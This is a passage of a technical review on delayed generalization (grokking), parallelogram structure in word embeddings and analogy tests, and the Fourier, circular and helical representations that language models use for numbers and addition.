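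The same inverse relation held for a transformer trained on modular addition, across roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay. On MNIST it held only for weight decay γ between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the networks generalized sooner than predicted. The QM9 run used no weight decay, so the predicted delay was infinite, yet the test error fell. Liu and colleagues infer some implicit regularization, meaning that the training procedure itself favoured a solution that generalizes. This is plausible, but they did not identify or measure the regularization.

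### What the extension left behind

The formula contains no embeddings. Liu and colleagues explain that the effective theory "only applies to algorithmic datasets", because nobody knows the best representation for other data. But anyone can plot training and test loss against the weight norm for any task with labelled examples, and they gave up the geometric part of the explanation to gain this generality.

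In the experiments on reviews and molecules, the researchers did not look for lines, circles or any other shape in the networks' representations. The results show that delayed generalization can be induced outside arithmetic, and they support an account of how long the delay lasts. They offer no evidence that a network arranges words or atoms in an orderly way, or that such an arrangement would help it generalize.

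Liu and colleagues returned to representations to explain why arithmetic networks grok with standard initial weights while image networks don't. They argue that the ideal weight norm depends on the representation. With random embeddings, the decoder has to learn the answer to each pair of numbers separately, but when the embeddings lie on a line, it only has to learn one answer for each possible total. For the numbers 0 to 9, that means 19 totals instead of 55 pairs. The simpler task needs smaller weights, so initial weights that suit random embeddings are too large once the line has formed.

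To test this, they fixed the embeddings at various mixtures of a random arrangement and a perfect line, and trained only the decoder. The mixture had little effect on the training loss but a strong effect on the test loss. A network can therefore fit its training data with a poor representation, and lowering the training loss only weakly favors a better one. They also trained a transformer on modular addition while holding its norm constant at a fairly low value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, which is good evidence that the growth of the weights during memorization contributes to the delay in generalization.

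The corresponding test on MNIST mixed each image with an ideal version in which every pixel had the value of the digit, so an ideal image of a 2 was all 2s. Neither loss changed much with the mixture. Liu and colleagues concluded that the raw pixels are already close to an optimal representation. On their account, the quality of the representation makes the difference between scoring 95 and 100 percent on MNIST, but between guessing and a perfect score in arithmetic.

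This explains why MNIST is a poor place to look for the effects seen in arithmetic, but the evidence is limited. The test used all 60,000 training images, but the delay appears with 1,000, and a better representation might matter more with that smaller set. The ideal images also contain the answer, so they don't show what a good representation of handwriting would look like.

### Objections to the weight-norm account

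Delayed generalization also occurs in models that are not neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that makes predictions from the similarity between inputs. For linear regression, they had to arrange the conditions carefully, using two training points, adding three misleading features, and setting the initial weights to 0.0005 for the useful feature and 0.9 for the misleading ones.

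One of the Gaussian processes that Miller and colleagues trained to learn a sine wave had only two adjustable settings, so they could plot its whole path. They tried three starting points and saw delayed generalization from only one, where the model was already accurate on the training data but too complex. The plot did not clearly show what Liu and colleagues had described, a shell of good solutions at a fixed distance from zero. Miller and colleagues consider that account too restrictive. They propose that a delay can arise whenever a model easily finds a complex solution that fits the data, and a penalty on complexity then slowly moves it towards a simpler one.

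Regularization remains central to Miller and colleagues' proposal, and the linear regression and Gaussian process classifiers they tested showed no delay without it. But they also cite Kumar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that neural networks can grok without an explicit regularization penalty. Kumar and colleagues attributed this to a shift from lazy training, in which a network's internal features hardly change, to rich training, in which they reorganize.

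A linear model has no learned embeddings. If it can still generalize late, then a delay by itself doesn't indicate that a good representation has been forming in the meantime.

A more recent objection concerns the norm itself. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) copied networks at many points during the plateau, when the networks had fitted the training data but still scored at chance on test data. They briefly raised or lowered each copy's weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the copy generalized. Changes made early in the plateau had no consistent effect. With changes made later in the plateau, larger increases brought generalization further forward and larger decreases delayed it more.

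In Lin and Wang's main task, judging whether two numbers are both odd or both even, the weight norm stayed within about 4 percent of its initial plateau value throughout. Changes in the norm also had almost no correlation with changes in the network's response. They conclude that a slow drift in the norm does not explain why the response became orderly. Their experiments still show that weight decay affects the timing, and they used only algorithmic tasks, so their results don't directly challenge the account of MNIST. However, a nearly constant norm is hard to reconcile with the simple derivation, in which the norm shrinks steadily until the network generalizes.

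Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that minimizing the weight-decay term is not enough for grokking. They argue that it only spreads a network's number embeddings evenly, and that the choice of training examples then sets an upper limit on test accuracy. If the training set leaves large gaps in the table of problems, a network with evenly spread embeddings will still fail on the problems in those gaps.

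### Measures that don't require a known answer

Most measures from arithmetic can be used to judge a representation only if its ideal shape is known. Gu and colleagues, for example, propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it closely follows the test loss in modular arithmetic. Calculating it requires knowing which tokens are consecutive, and most words have no such order. The distance can also be large when the embeddings form a good circle. On a circle of frequency 41, one of those in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, consecutive numbers lie more than a third of a turn apart.

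In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) offer measures that need only the examples' labels. During training, they separately track a network's encoder, which produces the representation, and its readout, the final linear layer that turns the representation into a score for each answer.

Chou and colleagues' main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. All inputs with the same label form a cloud of points in the representation. The researchers project these clouds onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension and find the smallest dimension at which flat boundaries can still separate the clouds at least half of the time. A low critical dimension means the classes are well separated. Other measures describe the clouds' size, dimension and alignment with one another.

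Two more measures concern the readout. A linear probe trained on the same representation shows how well the best simple readout could do. If the probe does much better than the network, that indicates a problem with the network's own readout. The last measure compares the similarity between representations with the similarity between labels, which indicates how easily further training would move the readout towards the right answers. Chou and colleagues calculate it separately for training and test examples.

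Chou and colleagues tested these measures on modular addition, on combining permutations of five objects, and on sparse parity, where the answer depends on only three of 40 inputs. The critical dimension fell gradually, whereas a sudden switch from lazy to rich training would have kept it level until test accuracy began to rise. About 20 to 80 percent of the fall on training examples came before test accuracy started to improve, as did 5 to 50 percent of the fall on test examples. Meanwhile, the readout learned in a direction that favoured the training examples, most strongly during the plateau. They conclude that the representation improves throughout, while the readout adapts faster and fits the training data too early.

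This agrees with the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured, but it doesn't depend on knowing the algorithm. However, the critical dimension shows only that classes have become easier to separate, so a circle and a less recognizable arrangement could have the same value. The alignment measures are more informative, since they changed in opposite directions in multilayer perceptrons and transformers, but they would not have led anyone to the trigonometric algorithm. The measures describe how a run has developed so far, and Chou and colleagues give no rule for forecasting when a new network will generalize.

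The same measures gave a very different result on the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and the accuracy of the linear probe fell, so training was making the representation worse. The network's gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger than the probe's. When Chou and colleagues restored the full training set and normal initial weights, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. They call the original case spurious grokking and attribute its delay to a badly adjusted readout on top of a deteriorating representation.

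Their control changed the amount of data and the initial weights together, so we cannot tell which was responsible. Whether "spurious" is a fair label also depends on how grokking is defined, since test accuracy did improve long after the network had fitted its training data. But the finding seriously weakens any claim that the MNIST run shows the same process as arithmetic, because the representation was improving during the plateau in arithmetic but getting worse on MNIST with the recipe that produces the delay.

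### Memorization and generalization in a language model

Liu and colleagues expected grokking to be easiest to observe where generalization depends on learning good representations from scratch. Language seems to fit this description, but at the time they had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models. They suggested that the best representation of language might be much messier than that of arithmetic, or that pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) means a model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch for each task.

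Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization during pretraining. They took ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They compared the copies' loss on samples of the training text with their scores on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject. Before asking the questions, they gave each copy a little extra training to follow instructions.

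Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a certain number of texts, and mathematics and code required many more than the other two subjects. The delay between memorization and improvement was also longer for groups of texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking because it happened at different times for different groups of data.

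This differs from grokking in arithmetic. OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, so it could reach a low loss on a text before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization. What they call memorization may therefore include a good deal of ordinary learning about language.

How they grouped the data also shaped the result. To plot the delays, they grouped benchmark questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same point in training, and matched each group with similar training texts. A group's accuracy is bound to rise steeply at that point because they chose its questions by when the model began to answer them reliably. The steepness is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, and the length of the delay depends on how well the texts and questions were matched.

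Li and colleagues used OLMoE's routing to study what changed inside the model after the loss had levelled off. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each text, they listed the most heavily used experts in every layer, which they call the text's pathway. Their first measure is the number of edits needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. The second measures how smoothly a text passes through the model by comparing the weighted average of the routing vectors for its experts in one layer with that in the next.

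After memorization, the pathways of different texts became more alike, especially in the early layers, but they diverged in the final layer. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to process different texts with shared machinery. Across the saved copies of the model, benchmark accuracy correlated at −0.93 to −0.98 with the distance between pathways and at 0.92 to 0.99 with the smoothness measure. Its correlations with training and validation loss were much less consistent. However, the published formula for the smoothness measure gives higher values to rougher pathways, while the results are reported as if higher values meant smoother ones.

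These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Li and colleagues compared at most ten copies, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities that move steadily during that period will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Without the earlier copies, the correlations also can't show whether the measures would have predicted the start of the rise. To test that, researchers would have to fix the measures in advance and use them to forecast the scores of a model still in training.

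The measures take little compute and don't require knowing the right representation of a text. But they track which experts process a text, and two texts can pass through the same experts while their representations differ in ways that matter for the answer. The measures also work only for mixture-of-experts models, and Li and colleagues leave an equivalent for other designs to future work.

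## Parallelograms in word embeddings

Researchers found a famous parallelogram in word embeddings almost a decade before Liu and colleagues studied parallelograms in embeddings learned for arithmetic. In many sets of learned word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Equivalently, E_king + E_woman ≈ E_man + E_queen, which has the same form as the condition E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n for numbers. A network trained to add can use the equalities between numbers to get correct answers. The standard methods for training word embeddings do not use analogies, so parallelograms in them need a different explanation, and critics doubt that word embeddings form parallelograms to any great extent.

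### The analogy test

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two small networks known as word2vec. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. Neither has a hidden layer, which made them fast enough to train on billions of words. The paper credited the "queen" example to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) and introduced a large test to measure how common such regularities are.

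"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" groups word pairs by relation, such as capital and country (Athens, Greece) or adjective and superlative (easy, easiest). Two pairs from the same group form a question, a : a* :: b : ?, and the method answers with the word whose vector is closest to a* − a + b. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. The test has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong.

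On a subset of these questions, word vectors of 50 numbers trained on 24 million words of text scored 13.4 percent. Increasing only the vector length to 600 raised the score to 24.0 percent, and increasing only the training text to 783 million words raised it to 23.2 percent. Doing both raised it to 50.4 percent. Random guessing would score close to zero, because there are tens of thousands of words to choose from.

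### The excluded words

Mikolov and colleagues mention in parentheses that their search discards the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) allowed those words as answers in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the word closest to b − a + a* was b in 93 percent of cases and a* in another 5 percent. In king − man + woman, b is "king" and a* is "woman", so the search would typically return "king".

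With the three words excluded, a correct answer may show only that b* is the closest remaining word to b. Linzen tested this with baselines that leave out or change part of the calculation. Choosing the nearest neighbour of b, without using the other pair, solved 70 percent of the questions about plurals. Subtracting the offset a* − a instead of adding it still solved 45 percent. Averaged over all categories, the full method scored 60 percent, the nearest neighbour of b about 24 percent, and the word nearest to a* and b together about 31 percent. The offsets therefore contribute, but much less than the full method's score suggests.

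Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if all pairs share the same offset. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90 to 53 percent for well-known capitals.

When the method excludes the words in the question, success is weaker evidence about the geometry, although a person solving an analogy would also rule them out, as Linzen acknowledges. This rule can also exclude the right answer. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) discusses questions about bias in embeddings, such as man : doctor :: woman : ?. The unbiased answer would be "doctor", which the rule excludes.

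### Separating the test from the regularity

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the analogy test is bad. In their analysis, the similarity between b and b* contributed more to the score than the similarity between the two offsets did. But they argue that a bad test does not show that the embeddings lack regular offsets.

They also found that parallel offsets alone do not show that an embedding encodes the relation between two words. Country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from France to Paris points in roughly the same direction as the offset from China to Beijing, but so does the offset from France to Beijing. For relations based on world knowledge, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198 for the real pairs and 0.260 when the researchers matched the first words with words from the wrong category.

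Their alternative, the pairing consistency score, is the probability that the offsets of two true word pairs from a relation are more parallel than the offsets of two shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They applied it to forty relations, with up to fifty word pairs each.

| Type of relation | word2vec accuracy, question words excluded | word2vec accuracy, question words allowed | Pairing consistency, word2vec | Pairing consistency, GPT-2 token embeddings |
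|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 | 0.651 |
| Derivation (words formed from other words) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.679 | 0.732 |
| World knowledge (such as capitals) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.559 | 0.513 |
| Word meaning (such as synonyms and opposites) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.539 | 0.508 |

Allowing the question words as answers slightly raised accuracy on world knowledge. This may be because two pairs can share an answer, as when two animals make the same sound, and excluding the question words then removes the correct answer.

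The reply is convincing for grammar but much less so for meaning, where scores are only a little above chance. The best-known examples, queens and capitals, fall in this weaker category. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related gap in language models, which generally do worse on analogies limited to meaning than on sets that include grammar.

Even regular offsets are far from identical. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) describes them as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than expected by chance. It warns that a theory built to explain high scores on the analogy test may explain a property of the test rather than of the embeddings.

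### How text could produce the shape

The leading explanation starts from how often words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the probability of word i and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur close together. The ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is 1 when the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and higher when they do so more often. One way to make embeddings is to find vectors whose dot products match M, or its logarithm, as closely as possible. With K dimensions, the best solution uses the matrix's K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

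Word2vec doesn't calculate this matrix. But according to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, an earlier analysis showed that such models learn the top eigenvectors of a matrix close to log M.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of attributes, each with two possible values, such as royal or not, and male or female. They assume each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby, so M(i, j) is a product with one factor per attribute. If the two values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the words share a value and 1 − s when they don't. The strength s lies between 0 and 1.

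### Four words and two attributes

"Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" cover the four combinations of royalty and gender. Korchinski and colleagues work through this case in symbols. As a numerical example, suppose the strength is 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. "King" and "queen" share royalty and differ in gender, so their entry in M is (1 + 0.64) × (1 − 0.25) = 1.23. The entry for "king" and "man" is (1 − 0.64) × (1 + 0.25) = 0.45, and the entry for "king" and "woman" is (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.27.

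The resulting 4 × 4 matrix has four eigenvectors. One is the same for every word, one separates royal words from the others, and one separates male from female words. The last follows the product of the two attributes. Their eigenvalues are 4, 2.56, 1 and 0.64, so embeddings with three dimensions leave out the product:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
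| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Now king − man + woman is (1, 0.8, 0.5), exactly the vector for "queen". With only two dimensions there would be no gender coordinate, so "king" and "queen" would be the same point and the analogy would have no unique answer.

Adding a fourth dimension, the product coordinate, breaks the parallelogram. This coordinate is 0.4 for "man" and "queen" and −0.4 for "woman" and "king". King − man + woman is therefore −1.2 in that coordinate, far from the 0.4 of "queen", and the nearest of the four words is now "king".

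Taking logarithms avoids this problem because logarithms turn products into sums. Log M has one term for royalty and one for gender, so the product pattern disappears. Korchinski and colleagues prove that in their model the parallelograms in log M are exact, however strong or weak the attributes are. The parallelograms in M itself are nearly exact only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength, and the embeddings have at most one more dimension than there are attributes.

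### Evidence for the account

Korchinski and colleagues made embeddings from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and tested them on Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. As their model predicts, log M gave higher accuracy than M, and accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions. Their published definition of accuracy uses the closest word in the whole vocabulary, without excluding the question words.

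The model also explains a surprising earlier result. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020 that analogies still hold even if researchers delete the sentences that contain both members of pairs such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues similarly set the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, and accuracy hardly fell. On their account, gender affects how often "king" appears near many other words, and the entries for those words are enough to place "king" correctly.

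The model gives a strong explanation of why parallelograms can arise without being an explicit training goal, but it is less clear how much of a real vocabulary it covers. The product structure follows from the assumption that attributes act independently, while Karkada and colleagues describe the attributes as "weakly correlated", which is a looser condition. Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies survived random noise and the random removal of 85 percent of the words, but neither test covers attributes that depend on each other. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

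Two-valued attributes cannot describe the months or the years. Karkada and colleagues instead use translation symmetry, which means that the co-occurrence of two items depends only on the distance between them.

### Different causes, different consequences

In the toy model of addition, the labels force the parallelogram, because an injective decoder must receive the same total for any two problems with the same answer. No label connects "king" and "woman" with "man" and "queen" in text, but the corpus contains the regularity, and a table of co-occurrence counts is enough to extract it without training a neural network.

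In the four-number example, leaving out 2 + 2 was enough to stop the line from forming, but removing the sentences that pair "king" with "queen" has little effect on the word parallelogram because many other words carry the same information.

The two models also differ in how a missing parallelogram affects performance. In the toy model, it can leave a particular sum unsolved. Word2vec is trained only to predict nearby words, which it can do reasonably well without completing any analogies.

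This makes a parallelogram count much harder to interpret as a measure of quality. For addition, the rule determines which parallelograms the representation quality index should count, but for text, researchers have to choose the list. Mikolov and colleagues' test set has 4,524 questions in the larger of its two categories on capitals but only 506 about gender, so an overall average mostly reflects the categories for which its designers could easily list examples.

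Researchers must also decide how nearly exact a parallelogram must be to count. They would find almost none under a strict threshold, even in embeddings that encode plurals, while a loose threshold would let them find parallelograms in embeddings that merely put countries in one region and capitals in another. The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Fournier and colleagues tested Numberbatch, whose embeddings also draw on an external source of knowledge about words. On inflections, Numberbatch scored 36.0 percent on the standard test, well below word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924.

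A high count of parallelograms in word embeddings is better evidence that the embeddings have captured patterns in the corpus than that a model will generalize. A good score on analogies does not by itself show that embeddings are useful in applications, though Mikolov and colleagues expected the two to go together. In the toy model of addition, by contrast, researchers could predict accuracy from the parallelograms and check the prediction.

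### Looking for parallelograms in larger models

Fournier and colleagues found the same contrast between grammar and meaning in the token embeddings of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. The embeddings had regular offsets for inflection and derivation, but hardly any for world knowledge or word meaning. This result applies only to the model's input vectors, and later layers could still build such regularities from context.

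In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues searched for parallelograms inside language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite representations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions often match recognizable concepts, so four of them might form a parallelogram just as four words do. Their first search found mostly noise. When they examined the model's representations of related words, they found that irrelevant properties such as word length were distorting the shapes. Removing the directions that encode such properties made the parallelograms much clearer. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because they chose which directions to keep using the known relations between the words.

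Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, tried to induce orderly shapes by changing how a network turns its final representation into probabilities. A standard network takes the dot product of the representation x with a weight vector w_i for each possible answer. Training can lower the loss indefinitely by making these products larger. Harmonic loss instead uses the distance d_i between x and w_i, and makes the probability of each answer proportional to 1/d_i^n. With n = 2 and two answers at distances 1 and 2, the closer one gets a probability of 0.8. The right answer's probability reaches 1 when x coincides with its weight vector, so training has a finite target.

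Baek and colleagues first tested harmonic loss on five synthetic tasks. In one, the network received three corners of a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid and had to name the fourth. Networks trained with harmonic loss almost always arranged their embeddings in the grid, with no variation in other dimensions. In modular addition, the embeddings of multilayer perceptrons formed a circle in almost every run with harmonic loss, but often did not with standard loss. For transformers, the two losses produced circles about equally often, though harmonic loss left less unexplained variation. Networks with harmonic loss also showed less grokking overall. These tasks have exact rules, so the results support the method where the right shape is already known.

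### What harmonic loss did on MNIST and GPT-2

The MNIST experiment did not involve parallelograms. Baek and colleagues used a single-layer network that connects each pixel directly to the ten answers, so there was no learned internal representation to analyse, and they plotted the weights instead. With harmonic loss, the weights for each digit looked like an image of that digit, and most weights at the edges were close to zero. This makes the network easier to interpret, but it follows quite directly from a loss that pulls the weights towards the centre of each class. Accuracy was 92.49 percent with harmonic loss and 92.50 percent with the standard loss.

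The GPT-2 experiment did measure parallelograms. The researchers trained a small version of the model, with 128 million parameters, with each loss on a large collection of web text. They then took twelve sets of related words and combined pairs into groups of four, such as "jump", "jumped", "fasten" and "fastened". They projected the token embeddings onto their first two principal components and calculated

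|E_jump + E_fastened − E_jumped − E_fasten| / σ,

where σ is the typical length of an embedding. This is zero for a perfect parallelogram. Over 10,000 groups of four, the model with harmonic loss had lower values on all twelve sets.

The result shows a difference between the two models in that plane, but it is weak evidence of better parallelograms in the embeddings as a whole. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, and four points can form a parallelogram in two of them while being irregular in the rest. The measure is also low whenever the two words in each pair lie close together, even if their offsets point in unrelated directions. Linzen found a similar problem in the analogy test, and a comparison with shuffled pairs, like that of Fournier and colleagues, would help rule it out here. The researchers also used only the last token of any word that the model splits up, and that token may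 be just an ending.

The model trained with harmonic loss also had a maximum learning rate ten times higher and a shorter warm-up, so the comparison does not show which difference changed the geometry. The two models' losses on held-out text were almost the same, 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 without. Even if the parallelograms are better, they improved the prediction of new text very slightly at most. Baek and colleagues did not intervene on the embeddings to test whether the model uses the parallelograms.

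## Numbers in language models

Numbers are closer to the tokens of an arithmetic task than any other words in a text. They have an agreed order and exact rules for combining them, and many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) give every whole number up to several hundred its own token. Researchers can therefore check whether the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on form the lines and circles that appear in small networks when they learn to add. Unlike those networks, a language model is trained on text in which numbers appear mostly in prices, dates and quantities, and only occasionally in sums.

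### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the power of each. In the resulting spectrum, a spike at period 10 means that some coordinates of the embeddings rise and fall once every ten numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and similar ones in other models. All four periods divide ten evenly, so together these waves can describe a number's last digit.

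They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74 percent of held-out questions correctly. To see what each layer contributed, they converted that layer's output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while many other MLPs raised the scores of numbers close to the correct answer, 108. According to Zhou and colleagues, slow waves give the approximate size of the answer and fast waves give its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

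They tested this by filtering one kind of wave out of the layers' outputs, with the boundary at a period of about ten.

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fitted the account. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6. This is strong causal evidence that the fine-tuned model builds its answers from both kinds of wave. However, the filters act on what each layer contributes to the answer, so they don't show how the model gets from the embeddings to the answer.

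Zhou and colleagues tested the embeddings in a separate experiment. GPT-2-small, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 53.95 percent accuracy. When they gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100 percent with all five random seeds. The pretrained embeddings help, but they also place numbers of similar size near each other, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the waves.

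Models without fine-tuning make similar mistakes. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was given four worked examples, 93 percent of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten. This would happen if the model worked out the last digit separately, but also if it used ordinary column addition and failed to carry.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025) also began by examining a model's errors in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They had Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, add several numbers at once. About 80 percent of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to give 633 or 823 than 834.

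This suggested that the model represents each digit separately. To check, they trained a circular probe for each digit position, which projects a representation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, so that 7 lies seven tenths of the way around. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one for each digit, so the digit circles don't depend on digits being separate tokens.

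Probes for digits in base 5 were right about 70 percent of the time, and those for the other small bases at most 16 percent. Probes that used a single circle for the whole value almost never gave the right number. An appendix to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports that the base-10 probes also reached 68.6 percent accuracy at the best layer on number words such as "twenty-two", which were not in their training set. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise found digits arranged around a circle in a model's deeper layers.

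Levy and Geva then changed the digits inside Llama. Reversing a representation along the two directions of a digit's circle should move that digit halfway around the circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", reversing the tens digit should produce 325. The intervention gave exactly the intended number 10 percent of the time for the tens digit and 15 percent for the others. About half of the results were close to the intended number, for instance with the digit off by one. A comparable intervention based on a straight line succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

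The circles therefore affect the answer, but intervening on them produced exactly the intended answer much less often than the probes read the number correctly. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information had already been passed on before they intervened at layer 3.

### The helix account

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent accuracy. The first principal component of GPT-J's representations rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99, while their spectrum had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A point that moves along a line while going around a circle traces a helix, so they modelled the representation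 of a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. They acknowledged this limitation and relied on interventions to decide whether the model uses that period.

The main test was activation patching, which copies a representation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model is processing 57 + 30, and the researcher replaces its representation of 57 with that of 12. If the replacement contains the information needed for addition, the model's score for the answer 42 should rise. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, the real representation raised the right answer's score by 8.34 on average. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. The increase was 6.83 for the circles without the line, 6.13 for the first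 nine principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the model damaged its addition about as much as removing the number's whole representation.

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but the helix doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers. On whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix restored less of the right answer's score than the principal components did.

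In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Only part of the network seems to be needed. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84 percent of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95 percent of the MLPs' effect. With about 1 percent of the MLPs' units active and the rest held at their average values, the model still completed 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those units with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

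Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the procedure found in small networks. However, they could not isolate the third step, in which two helices become one, so they have not shown that the model multiplies sines and cosines as the Clock does. Finding a helix for a + b is not enough to show this, because the Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues also produce scores based on the sum. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses. The fit was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

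The linear part also matters more here than the patching results suggest. All four periods divide evenly into 100, so the circles put 8 and 108 in the same place. This causes no problem for inputs below 100, but the sums go up to 198. The researchers found that some units' effects on the answer scores had a period of 200, which may help to distinguish sums below 100 from those of 100 or more.

GPT-J's errors support the periodic account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was ten too low in 45.7 percent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 percent. The answers that were ten too low did not occur mainly when the last digits added up to ten or more, so failure to carry does not explain them. The model's final scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so answers that are off by ten also receive high scores.

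Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model uses circles for ordinary addition, even though a line is enough in principle, because a line requires too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, with a nearly perfect correlation (R² = 0.997), and added numbers by their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with over 80 percent for the model itself. Levy and Geva similarly argue that an error of 1 percent can turn 120 into 121 on a line, but is too small to change any digit when each digit has its own circle.

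### How similar models are

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compares number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It measures how similar the embeddings of every pair of numbers are within each model, then correlates those similarities between models. This can detect a shared shape even when two models encode it in different coordinates. In every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for a random sample of word pieces, though some Phi models matched the others less well.

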